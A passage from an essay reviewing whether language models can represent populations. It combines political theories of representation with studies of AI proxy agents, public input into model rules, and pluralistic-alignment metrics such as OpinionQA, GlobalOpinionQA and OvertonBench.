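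Fossen answers the objection by distinguishing between acting for someone, as the lawyer does for her client, and portraying them as something. He calls the description in a portrayal the characterisation, and adds it to Saward's scheme. In the paper, the people of Japan are the referent, and the characterisation is the profile's description of them, for example as people who value thrift. The referent and the characterisation together make up the object.

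The paper portrays the Japanese, but it does not show that the model acts for them. Readers can accept the portrait without giving the model any role. A company that lets the model answer on behalf of Japanese customers is making a further claim, and an accurate portrait is not enough to justify it.

Acting for a group also takes more than persuading an audience. Pitkin said that representatives must be responsive to the people they represent. Constructivists, who hold that representation helps to shape a group, object that a representative can hardly follow wishes she has helped to create. Fossen replies that being responsive means being able to justify one's actions by appeal to the interests of the represented, who owe no such justification in return. Representatives may influence what people want, but they must treat their own view of people's interests as fallible and open to challenge.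 Someone who ignores all criticism is not really representing the group, even if their view of its interests is right.

This gives the policy team something to check. Suppose a farmer reads the briefing and says that bad harvests have nothing to do with her objection. The team, not the chatbot, is starting to act for the farmers if it looks into what she said and corrects the text. It has only persuaded the councillors if it leaves the text alone because they liked it.

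Fossen admits that his account can't settle who rightly represents whom. Persuasion can also affect whether people object to a claim to represent them. He describes a king who grows more majestic from seeing a majestic portrait of himself. Similarly, Japanese people who keep hearing that the Japanese value thrift may come to describe themselves as thrifty. Salkin adds that a marginalised group's silence may reflect a lack of power rather than consent. Fossen therefore sees promise in the political theorist Lisa Disch's idea that a political system is more representative when it draws out objections.

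The researchers could do this on a small scale by publishing the Japanese paper's profile in Japanese and paying people across the country to criticise it. Fossen distinguishes two objections they might hear, "that's not who we are" and "I'm not one of you". A Korean family that has lived in Osaka for three generations might raise either. The researchers would have to re-examine the profile's content to answer the first, and whom they had counted as Japanese to answer the second.

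## Authority from the represented and their power to correct

On the formalistic view, someone represents a population only if the population has given them the authority to act for it and can later correct or remove them. Researchers who publish a description of a population can still ignore every objection to it, so on this view they do not represent that population, and neither does a model based on their description.

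The view is easiest to defend with a case in which only authority is missing. Suppose a farmer in the water district has a sister who means well and knows exactly how the farmer will vote on the charge. The farmer might even trust her. If the sister filled in the farmer's ballot, she would vote as the farmer would have, but the vote would still be void because only the farmer had the right to cast it.

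Authority from the represented also settles disagreements that the other views leave open, such as whether representatives should follow instructions or use their own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one way to resolve this is to "let the people decide", since a fair procedure allows voters to choose the kind of representative they want. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) gives another reason for letting the people decide, which is that officials have power over citizens and an equal vote gives every citizen the same share in controlling them.

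Critics point out that the view sets no standard for conduct in office and barely accounts for the charities, companies and international bodies that already shape policy on behalf of people who never chose them. It also seems to leave children and future generations with no representatives. A defender can answer that these groups have guardians or advocates, who need a different justification because the people they speak for can't dismiss them. Elections alone don't guarantee authorisation either, since some regimes hold regular votes while the people in power harass the opposition and misuse state resources. Authorisation has to include a real chance to choose someone else.

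### Authorising a model

Millions of people can use a model without authorising it to represent anyone. Salkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that authorisation requires people to grant power consciously, whereas an audience can make someone a spokesperson without noticing.

A farmer who tells an AI agent to dispute her water bill has authorised it. She knows the task and can call it off. But she can authorise it only for herself. A model that spoke for all the district's residents, or for all Indians, would need to be authorised by a collective procedure, such as a referendum or a decision by an elected body. If the district's adults voted 560 to 440 to let a model answer consultations for them, it would also represent the 440, just as a member of parliament represents people who voted for someone else, and it could do so even if its answers matched no one's opinion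 of the charge.

The residents would also have to know what they were approving. A member of parliament remains the same person throughout a term, but a company may replace a model several times a year, and approval of one version does not obviously cover the next. The district could vote on every new version, though such frequent votes would be tiresome. Or it could authorise the company to choose versions, much as a client hires a law firm and lets it assign the staff. The company would then be the representative, and the model would be a tool it uses.

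### Punishment and explanation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge found that people use "accountability" in two senses. In one, voters hold representatives to account by punishing bad performance, usually at the next election. In the other, representatives give an account of what they did and why.

The threat of replacement does not affect a model's answers, so any sanction has to fall on the company. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways of holding international bodies to account, including court penalties, loss of funding, loss of customers and damage to a reputation. AI companies face all four, but the people a model is supposed to represent control few of them. If the water district's council buys a model that misdescribes the farmers, the council is the customer. The farmers can vote out the councillors, and a new council can cancel the contract,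 which may persuade the company to change the model. Any of these steps may fail, and a company with thousands of other customers may hardly notice the lost contract.

Companies find explanation easier. Mansbridge calls it narrative accountability when it goes only one way, as when the US Supreme Court publishes its opinions, and deliberative accountability when both sides ask and answer questions. OpenAI provides narrative accountability through its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which gives the reasons behind the document and introduces tests of how well the models comply. A user who dislikes an answer can therefore find out whether the company intended it. Deliberative accountability would also require OpenAI to discuss its reasons with the people its models affect and find out whether they still agree with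 it.

### Choosing an agent who already agrees

Monitoring and punishing representatives takes effort, and it assumes that their interests conflict with those of voters. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) describes an alternative in which voters look for a candidate who already wants what they want, for her own reasons, and then leave her largely alone. This is efficient when her future decisions are hard to predict, she is hard to monitor and she needs to act flexibly. She must have a reputation for competence and honesty that voters can verify. Mansbridge still expects the representative to explain herself and voters to keep sanctions in reserve.

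Such an arrangement would suit a general-purpose model because it answers questions that nobody foresaw, in conversations that hardly anyone reviews. Developers can also test it more thoroughly than voters can test a politician by asking it thousands of questions before anyone relies on it. A farmers' association could give several models consultations it has already answered and choose the model whose responses came closest to its own.

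The difficulty is that a new version of a model lacks the reputation a politician builds over years while her opponents look for lapses. Good answers on a test show how the model handles similar questions, but they are weaker evidence that it will pursue the same aim on unfamiliar ones. When Fulay and colleagues asked models to judge what was good for imaginary voters, the models' votes shifted towards the default stances of the models themselves. Testing how well the same models predicted those voters' opinions would not have revealed this shift.

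Mansbridge's candidate also has her own reasons for sharing the voters' aims. A model's tendencies come from its training, and the company can change them in the next version for commercial or legal reasons. An association that selected a model would need to repeat its tests after every update and keep the right to cancel.

### An agent that leads to the same decision

Several teams have built agents that act for a particular person, who can at least say what she wants. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a formal test of whether such an agent represents that person faithfully.

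The obvious requirement is that the agent should say exactly what the person would have said. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because two differently worded comments can have the same effect on a decision. It can also be too lenient, because a small error in one remark may grow as the discussion continues. They ask instead whether the group reaches an equivalent decision. Let ω be the decision when everyone takes part in person, and ω′ the decision when agents replace some or all of them. The measure is

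*D* = max *L*(E[*Q*(ω)], E[*Q*(ω′)])

*Q* gives each participant's payoff, meaning how good the decision is for them, and E averages it over the different ways the same discussion could turn out. *L* measures the gap between the two sets of payoffs. The maximum is the largest gap across all the decision procedures and ways of scoring payoffs that the researchers are considering. If *D* is zero, the agents are perfect representatives.

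The team tested this on records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The team trained models to write the critiques, using data from four-fifths of the participants, and tested them on the rest. When the trained agents' critiques replaced the real ones, the payoffs from the revised statements fell little or not at all. Untrained versions of the same models did significantly worse.

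A separate model, not the participants, judged these results by estimating how far each person would have agreed with each statement. The agents also came in only after real people's opinions had shaped the draft. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They propose their agents for simulating decisions, so that designers can improve a procedure before people use it, and not as substitutes for human accountability.

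Under this definition, an agent can also misrepresent someone and still count as a perfect representative if it doesn't change the outcome. The mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, so what a single agent wrote often made little difference. In the water district, suppose a farmer opposes the charge but her agent votes yes, changing the result from 560–440 to 561–439. The charge passes either way, so on that vote the agent counts as a perfect representative, although the farmer would say that it had stolen her vote. Researchers could catch this agent by including very close votes in the test. But an agent that passed every such test would only have shown that it can predict what she would do, which her sister can also do.

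### A right to correct that few people use

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website that lets people correct their agents. A user's agent interviews her, keeps notes in a memory file and joins online deliberations on her behalf, often without consulting her first. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The user can edit anything her agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. Each week she gets an email about the recent action by her agent that another model judged most likely to misrepresent her.

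Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with a mean similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer memory files did not make the opinions more distinctive. The agents may have filled gaps in their information about users with the model's default responses. The evidence is thin because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

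Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever used their power to revise one. The others may have been satisfied, may not have cared about a discussion with no consequences, or may never have looked. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, so the users' silence does not show that they consented. Editing the memory file changed what the agent wrote in future, but users had to find and edit each earlier opinion separately. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with how active the agent has been.

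Low and Duys warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that if users never return, their agents end up reflecting the company that built the underlying model. They also explain how an agent's questions can influence its user before it has written anything. A parent asked how worried they are about children's mental health online will lean towards banning social media for under-15s, but will lean against a ban if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers can do online. A right to edit does little about this, because the parent may recognise either opinion as their own.

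### What people think of being represented by an agent

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people how satisfied they were with such agents. They recruited 746 Americans through an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person helped divide a hypothetical AI safety budget among four priorities, using three methods. In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents playing invented people. In the representative method, an agent interviewed the person and then debated in their place. In the simplest method, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone.

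Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On this rating, the representative closed only a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but it closed 68% on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on one about the fairness of the procedure.

Nobody in the study had a discussion with other humans. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with that, opinion split evenly.

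Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and their answers about accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction, so they were missing something else. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", which is roughly what the formalistic view would predict, and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Participants whose agents were told to be less cooperative were keener on being represented.

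That preference could cause trouble if everyone acted on it. In 5,947 simulated debates, Anthis and colleagues gave the agents random instructions and measured how close the final budget came to the one each agent's invented client wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the client's preferred figures. Exaggerating the figures helped less than stating them plainly. Speaking later also helped, as did running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four rival models. A farmer who knew to ask for a wordy, uncooperative agent would therefore have more say over the water charge than a neighbour who kept the default settings. An election avoids this by counting every ballot once, however strongly the voter feels.

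### Public input into a model's rules

AI companies have also consulted the public about rules that apply to all their users. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own.

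The organisers condensed the results into 75 principles and compared them with Anthropic's existing 58, as Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reported. Researchers then trained a language model on the public's list, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles make democratic oversight easier, because people can understand the rules and help to write them. Anthropic's policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) concludes that public input can reveal blind spots and improve a model's behaviour.

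These participants had more influence over a model than people who answer a values survey, because they knew they were choosing rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. But they did not vote on whether Anthropic should adopt the result for its products. Farrell's objection to representative samples applies here too, since other Americans had not authorised these 1,000 people and could not hold them to account. Users in other countries had no part in the process.

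OpenAI ran a more international study two years later, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants did not review themselves. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. That figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret it differently. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

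Researchers, partly with the help of a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside, either on principle or because they were impractical. Public input was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* confirms that the company still makes the final decision. Any employee can propose a change, a group of staff from across the company approves the final version, and public feedback is one of several inputs.

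OpenAI has some good reasons to keep a veto. Participants ranked answers to particular prompts without being asked to weigh wider risks, such as a permissive rule enabling large-scale political manipulation. Constitutional democracies also limit what elected governments may do, but independent courts enforce those limits. OpenAI, by contrast, consults the public, decides what to adopt and judges whether its own refusals were justified.

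In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of what the participants had asked for. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, including many criteria that participants wrote themselves. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria ruled out moral commentary, while another called for pointing out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, 982 participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time.

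Outsiders can use the criteria to check whether OpenAI's models behave as the participants wanted, which makes it easier to demand an explanation when they don't. The criteria do not bind the company, and Hitzig and colleagues state that they represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. A company that wanted to give the public real authority could announce beforehand which rules the public will decide and put the final wording to a vote. It would also have to repeat the vote periodically so that people could reverse choices they regretted.

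### Proxies at the ballot box

Lazar and Manuali think authorisation matters much less for a chatbot's behaviour than for the powers of the state, and they see little harm in using language models to consult people about chatbots. But they object to letting models stand in for voters. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for such proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

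Schneier and Sanders argue that politicians learn very little from elections, because voters choose between candidates on a few main issues and the winner has to guess their views on the others. A ballot measure allows only a yes or a no, and a popular idea can fail because of its wording. An AI proxy that had learned a voter's views could help her decide hundreds of detailed questions. More speculatively, it could vote for her and consult her when it was unsure, or join millions of other proxies in a legislature. People whose candidates always lose would then have a representative of their own. This is attractive on the formalistic view, because each voter would appoint her own proxy and could dismiss it at any time, which nobody can do to a member of parliament.

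Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent people badly and that proxies might follow voters' preferences more closely. They worry mainly about whether the losing side has a reason to accept the result. People who lose a majority vote have one, because they can see how it was decided. But if a language model combines everyone's views into one policy, nobody can inspect or repeat the steps, and the losers may reasonably suspect bias or tampering. This objection is much weaker if the proxies only cast ballots and officials count them in the usual way, although a voter may still not know why her proxy voted as it did.

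Lazar and Manuali also argue that democracy changes people's minds by making them deal with opponents, and that a proxy working from an old survey treats its owner's views as fixed. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives this only limited support. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after debating for themselves and by 13.9 points when an agent debated for them. However, their opponents were all AI agents, and human opponents might have changed more minds. Lazar and Manuali add that political conflict brings out information and new proposals that deputies working from existing preferences would miss.

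Schneier and Sanders share some of these fears. They write that people could lose the habit of democracy, or come to believe the AI's version of their preferences. Proxies could also favour the views of the company that built them, or hackers could take them over. For now they want AI to increase people's own involvement in politics. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens find, translate and understand information. They hold that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, so a person represented by a proxy would lose something even if the proxy were perfectly accurate.

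Schneier and Sanders's safeguard against error is that a proxy can check its guesses with its owner as often as she likes. Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents, but little depended on what those agents wrote, and people might take more care over a law. The water district could require each farmer to confirm her proxy's vote on the charge before officials counted it, so that she authorised every vote herself. If the district put hundreds of questions to her in a year, she would probably start confirming votes without reading them.

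## Which notion alignment evaluations assume

Researchers who test whether a model is aligned with a population compare the model's answers with people's answers and turn the difference into a score, which they often describe in terms of representation. They rarely ask who authorised the model or who can correct it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, called their score "representativeness". *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, uses the same word for a score with a different formula, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, present "culture representation scores". How much we can learn about representation from such a score depends on the kind of alignment the researchers were aiming for and on how they calculated the score.

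### Three kinds of alignment

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the usual definitions of distributional, steerable and Overton alignment.

For distributional alignment, a developer first chooses a reference population, the defined set of people whose answers count. The model succeeds if it gives each answer *y* to each question *x* as often as those people do:

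*P*(model answers *y* to *x*) = *P*(people answer *y* to *x*)

For steerable alignment, the model also receives a perspective *a*, which can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. The model succeeds if its response is consistent with *a*. For example, a model told to answer as someone who puts small farms first should argue from that priority throughout, whatever the district as a whole thinks.

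Overton alignment is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window *W*(*x*) as the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, and a response succeeds if it covers the whole set. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A response about the charge would have to include the danger to the wells, the farmers' complaint about fairness, and perhaps a compromise such as a lower rate for small farms.

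Distributional alignment applies the descriptive view of representation to the spread of answers. It suits researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a survey. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model aligned this way would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match.

Steerable alignment resembles a delegate's obedience, except that the instruction comes from the user rather than the group. A townsperson can ask a model to argue as a farmer would without any farmer knowing. Even if the model portrays farmers faithfully, that does not make it their delegate. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "farmer" encourages stereotypes.

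Overton alignment drops proportionality, so it is closer to Young's view that a discussion needs each group's perspective, however small the group. Its main danger is false balance, since a response can make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

### OpinionQA and the order of the answers

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each option, and compared the result with the answers of the whole US public and of 60 demographic groups. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the formula. For one question it is

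score = 1 − *W*(model, people) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of options and *W* is the Wasserstein distance. To calculate *W*, imagine the model's answers as piles of earth along the scale, and move earth until the piles match the people's answers. *W* is the least work that this takes, counting the share of earth moved times the number of steps. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers average it over all the questions.

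Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because the answers to most survey questions have an order. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Many other measures would treat the two models as equally wrong.

Suppose half a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. Model A always answers 3. Its answers would all have to move two steps to match the population's, so *W* is 2 and the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Model B answers 2 or 4 equally often. Its answers would have to move only one step, so *W* is 1 and the score is 0.75. Model B scores higher, although nobody in the population gives either of its answers.

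On this question, 0.5 is also the lowest score any model can get. A model that always answers 1, siding completely with half the population, gets 0.5, as model A does. A model that picks one of the five answers at random gets 0.8. Liu and colleagues used the same formula to compare models with survey respondents in 66 countries, and GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. A reader can't judge how good that score is without knowing how random answers would score on the same questions.

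*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an idea of how much a model's score can improve merely because it spreads its probability more evenly over the options. Jo trained a small Llama model on part of OpinionQA, which reduced the average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting only the setting that controls this spread reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17. That setting cannot change which answer the model prefers, so roughly half of the improvement was possible without the model learning anything about public opinion. In a companion experiment with questions from a game show, the trained model became worse at creative tasks.

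A high score on OpinionQA would support a descriptive claim about the American public, limited to the questions and options that Pew wrote. Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, partly because a model could match a group more closely by repeating that group's racist views.

### GlobalOpinionQA and positions on a map

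Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to many countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The score for each question is

score = 1 − *JS*(model, country)

where *JS* is the Jensen-Shannon distance. *CultureBank* (2024), which uses the same score, writes the distance out as

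*JS*(*P*, *Q*) = √( ½ *KL*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *KL*(*Q*‖*M*) )

*P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers, and *M* is their average. *KL*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly *M* describes *P* and *Q*. If the model and the country answer identically, *M* matches both and the distance is 0. If they have no answer in common, the distance reaches its maximum, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms.

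In the example, the population answers only 1 and 5, and neither model ever does. With base-2 logarithms, both models therefore score 0, even though model B is closer. Natural logarithms would give both about 0.17. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses base 2, but warns that its GlobalOpinionQA results are not comparable with those of other studies because it selected questions and processed answers differently.

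Neither formula suits every question. A scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" has an order that the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores. But one question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. Those options have no natural order, so counting steps between them makes little sense.

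A third measure places the model and the country on a cultural map, as Tao and colleagues did in 2024 with the Inglehart-Welzel map. The measure is the straight-line distance between the two points:

*d* = √( (*x*ₘ − *x*₍c₎)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*₍c₎)² )

Here *x* and *y* are positions on the map's two axes, m stands for the model and c for the country. The country's position is an average over its respondents. In the one-question example, the population, model A and model B all have an average of 3, so comparing averages would give both models a perfect score. The table also includes the model that answers at random.

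| Model's answers | Gap between averages | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 (model A) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 equally often (model B) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 at random | 0 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

A short distance on the map would support only the weak descriptive claim that the model takes the country's average position. In a divided country, that may be a position hardly anyone holds. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues advise researchers to compare full distributions of answers.

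*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as tests of distributional alignment but cites Tao and colleagues under steerable alignment. In practice researchers use the same distances for both. They ask a question once with no perspective and once with a country or group in the prompt, and check whether the answers move closer to that group's. Wu and Bodhwani, in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, express this as

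improvement = *D*(unsteered model, group) − *D*(steered model, group)

where *D* is any of the distances. They stress that a model can move a long way without becoming faithful. The early model that Durmus and colleagues tested almost never called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable when they simply asked it the question. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time. About 31% of Russians had given that answer, and 42.1% had called it acceptable, which the model chose 0.5% of the time. The model had responded to the instruction by exaggerating what makes Russians seem different.

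### The right total from two wrong groups

Even a perfect match between two spreads can hide large errors. In the water district, 56% of adults support the charge, made up of 80% of the 600 townspeople and 20% of the 400 farmers. Suppose that a model answers yes 60% of the time when speaking as a townsperson and 50% of the time when speaking as a farmer. Its overall share of yes answers is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%

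This matches the district's total exactly, so the model scores perfectly on it under both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. But the model is off by 20 percentage points for the town and 30 for the farms, which gives it OpinionQA scores of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two groups. The errors cancel out because it underestimates the town's supporters by 120 and overestimates the farms' by 120.

Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example, in which a model swaps the opinions of two equally large groups and still matches the total. Reporting each group separately would reveal both errors. But researchers can divide a sample only so far, because the shares become less certain as the groups get smaller.

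The distance can also be small when a model leaves out an opinion entirely. Suppose that 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third, and that a model gives the first two answers 70% and 30% of the time. Only a tenth of the model's answers would have to change to match the group, yet it never gives the third answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for missing answers as well as reporting the distance.

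A model's score can also depend on how researchers obtain its spread of answers. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the spread from the probability that the model gave each option, whereas Liu and colleagues had models write out percentages, such as 31% for the first answer and 4% for the second. A model that can write accurate percentages may still give the same answer to nearly every user who asks for its view.

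### Predicting each person's answer

Developers of personal agents and "digital twins" usually report accuracy, the share of people whose answer the model predicts correctly:

accuracy = number of correct predictions / number of predictions

When people give ratings, researchers can instead report the average size of the error. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how 100 Americans would rate statements about abortion on a scale from 0 to 6, given each person's written views and ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

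A model can be accurate about individuals without being accurate about the population, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a model predicts yes for every townsperson and no for every farmer. It is right about 480 people in the town and 320 on the farms, an accuracy of 80%. But its predictions show no disagreement within either group, and they put total support at 60% instead of 56%. Another model that assigned yes to 560 residents chosen at random would get the total exactly right but would be right about only 51% of individuals.

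High accuracy supports part of the case for treating a model as a delegate, but it does not show that anyone has appointed the model as one. It also does not show whether the model has the judgment a trustee needs, because the most accurate model would predict people's mistakes too.

### Asking people whether a response represents them

All the measures so far compare a model with answers that people gave earlier, for another purpose. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead showed people the models' responses. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics and values. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of the questions in their own words and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' answers. A program grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. Participants also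 read responses from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each response represented their perspective.

A response covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give it an average rating of at least 4. Its score is

coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints

and a model's overall score is its average coverage. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that covered only stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. In a second version of the score, each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it, and the same response would get 0.66.

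The eight models, all since superseded, averaged 0.39 on the first version. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight responses covered it would raise the score to only 0.687. On the second version, seven of the eight scored lower than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings vary more in large groups, which would make it harder for a response to reach an average of 4. Participants may also have understood the question in different ways. A response might state a farmer's objection to the charge fairly in one paragraph, then discuss the wells for three more. She could rate it highly because it includes her view, or poorly because it does not take her side. A group's average can also be high even when a response leaves some of its members out. If 80% of a group rate a response 5 and the rest rate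 it 1, the average is 4.2 and the viewpoint counts as covered.

The formula does not penalise a response for including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with what they call validity, the share of the views in a response that people support. This matters once developers train models for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a list of reference perspectives without repeating themselves. One model with 3 billion parameters covered more of the list than an OpenAI model with 20 billion. But another language model had written the original perspectives and people had only reviewed them, so a high score on that list is weaker evidence about what a population thinks than a high score on OvertonBench.

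Coverage also depends on what the model knows about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user revealed a belief. A model could cover views well when the user hasn't revealed a belief, but still leave out the case for the charge when a farmer mentions that she opposes it.

OvertonBench comes closer than the other measures to letting people judge how a model portrays them. A high score would support the claim that people with different views recognise those views in what the model writes. This claim is still descriptive, even though the people described are the judges. The symbolic view also depends on people's reactions, but to the model's standing, which the participants did not rate. They rated a text, and someone can find her opinion well expressed in a response without feeling that the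 model is hers.

### The same arithmetic in the study of parliaments

Political scientists faced a similar problem of measurement long before there were language models. They use the word "congruence" for the agreement between voters and politicians, usually on a scale from left to right. Golder and Stramski, in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions* (2010), compared the whole spread of voters' positions with the whole spread of legislators' positions. At each point on the scale, their measure takes the share of voters at or below that point and the share of legislators at or below it, and it adds up the gaps:

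gap = Σ | *F*(voters) − *F*(legislators) |

On a single scale with evenly spaced points, this is the same quantity as the Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, the shares of the population at or below points 1 to 5 are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For model B they are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The gaps are 0.5 at point 1 and 0.5 at point 4, which add up to 1, the same distance found by moving earth. OpinionQA's score is therefore 1 minus the ratio of this measure of congruence to its largest possible value.

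In *A new measure of congruence*, Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017) introduced the general form of the distance to political science under its other name, the earth mover's distance. They criticized older measures partly for limiting researchers to comparing voters and politicians on one dimension at a time. OpinionQA has the same limit because it treats each question separately and so ignores how people combine their opinions.

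Congruence is not a settled standard for good representation in parliaments either. Shim and Gherghina (2020) conclude in *Measuring the mass-elite preference congruence* that, despite a large literature, researchers have not agreed on what congruence means or how to measure it. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020) describe it as a "static" measure of representation. A close match between politicians and voters at one moment does not show which group followed the other, or whether the politicians would respond if voters changed their minds. Scoring a language model on how well it matches last year's survey has the same weakness, because a model that could never change could score just as well.

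Louwerse and Andeweg also want researchers to follow the whole chain from voters through their representatives to the policies that result. Golder and Stramski found that countries with proportional elections had legislatures that resembled their voters more closely, but their governments were not substantially closer to the voters than governments elsewhere. A match at one step therefore does not ensure a match at the next. A model's answers to survey questions are likewise an early step, followed by the advice it gives and what people do with that advice.

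### Where the research has concentrated

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects that were available by mid-October 2026. They classified only the 29 that both stated what the model should do with disagreement and compared the model with real data about a defined set of people. Some of these had more than one aim or reference population, so there were 38 cases in total.

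| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

Almost nine in ten cases concern distributional or steerable alignment. The four Overton cases all use a whole population, so none of them checks whether a response covers the views within a particular country or group. No study in the table was designed to detect a response that includes "the farmers' view" of the water charge but leaves out the fifth of farmers who support it.

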